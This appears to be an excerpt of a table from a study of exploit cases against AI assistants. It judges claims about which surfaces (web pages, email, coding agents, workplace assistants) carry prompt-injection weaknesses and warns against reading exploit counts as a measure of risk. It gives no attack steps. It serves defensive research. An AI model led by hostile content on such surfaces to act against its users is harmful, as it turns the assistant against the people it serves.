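| Web pages are the most common single surface in the collection | Yes, but the lead is fragile | One researcher supplied six of the eight cases |
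| Exploits on a surface appear once products can read it | It suggests this | The timing fits, but researchers also turn to new products |
| Weaknesses in workplace assistants are widespread | It suggests this | Several independent groups found them, but four researchers chose which cases to include |
| Attackers prefer the surface with the most exploits | No | The count depends on effort, yield and publication, and attackers' choices are not among them |
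| A surface with few exploits is safe | No | Researchers may have tested it little or published little of what they found |
| A surface with no CVEs has no serious flaws | No | Three vendors paid for flaws in coding agents without assigning one |
| Email is riskier for users than web pages, or the reverse | No | Nobody has published how much of each assistants read |
| Attackers are abandoning the web | No | The web's share fell because exploits on other surfaces grew faster |
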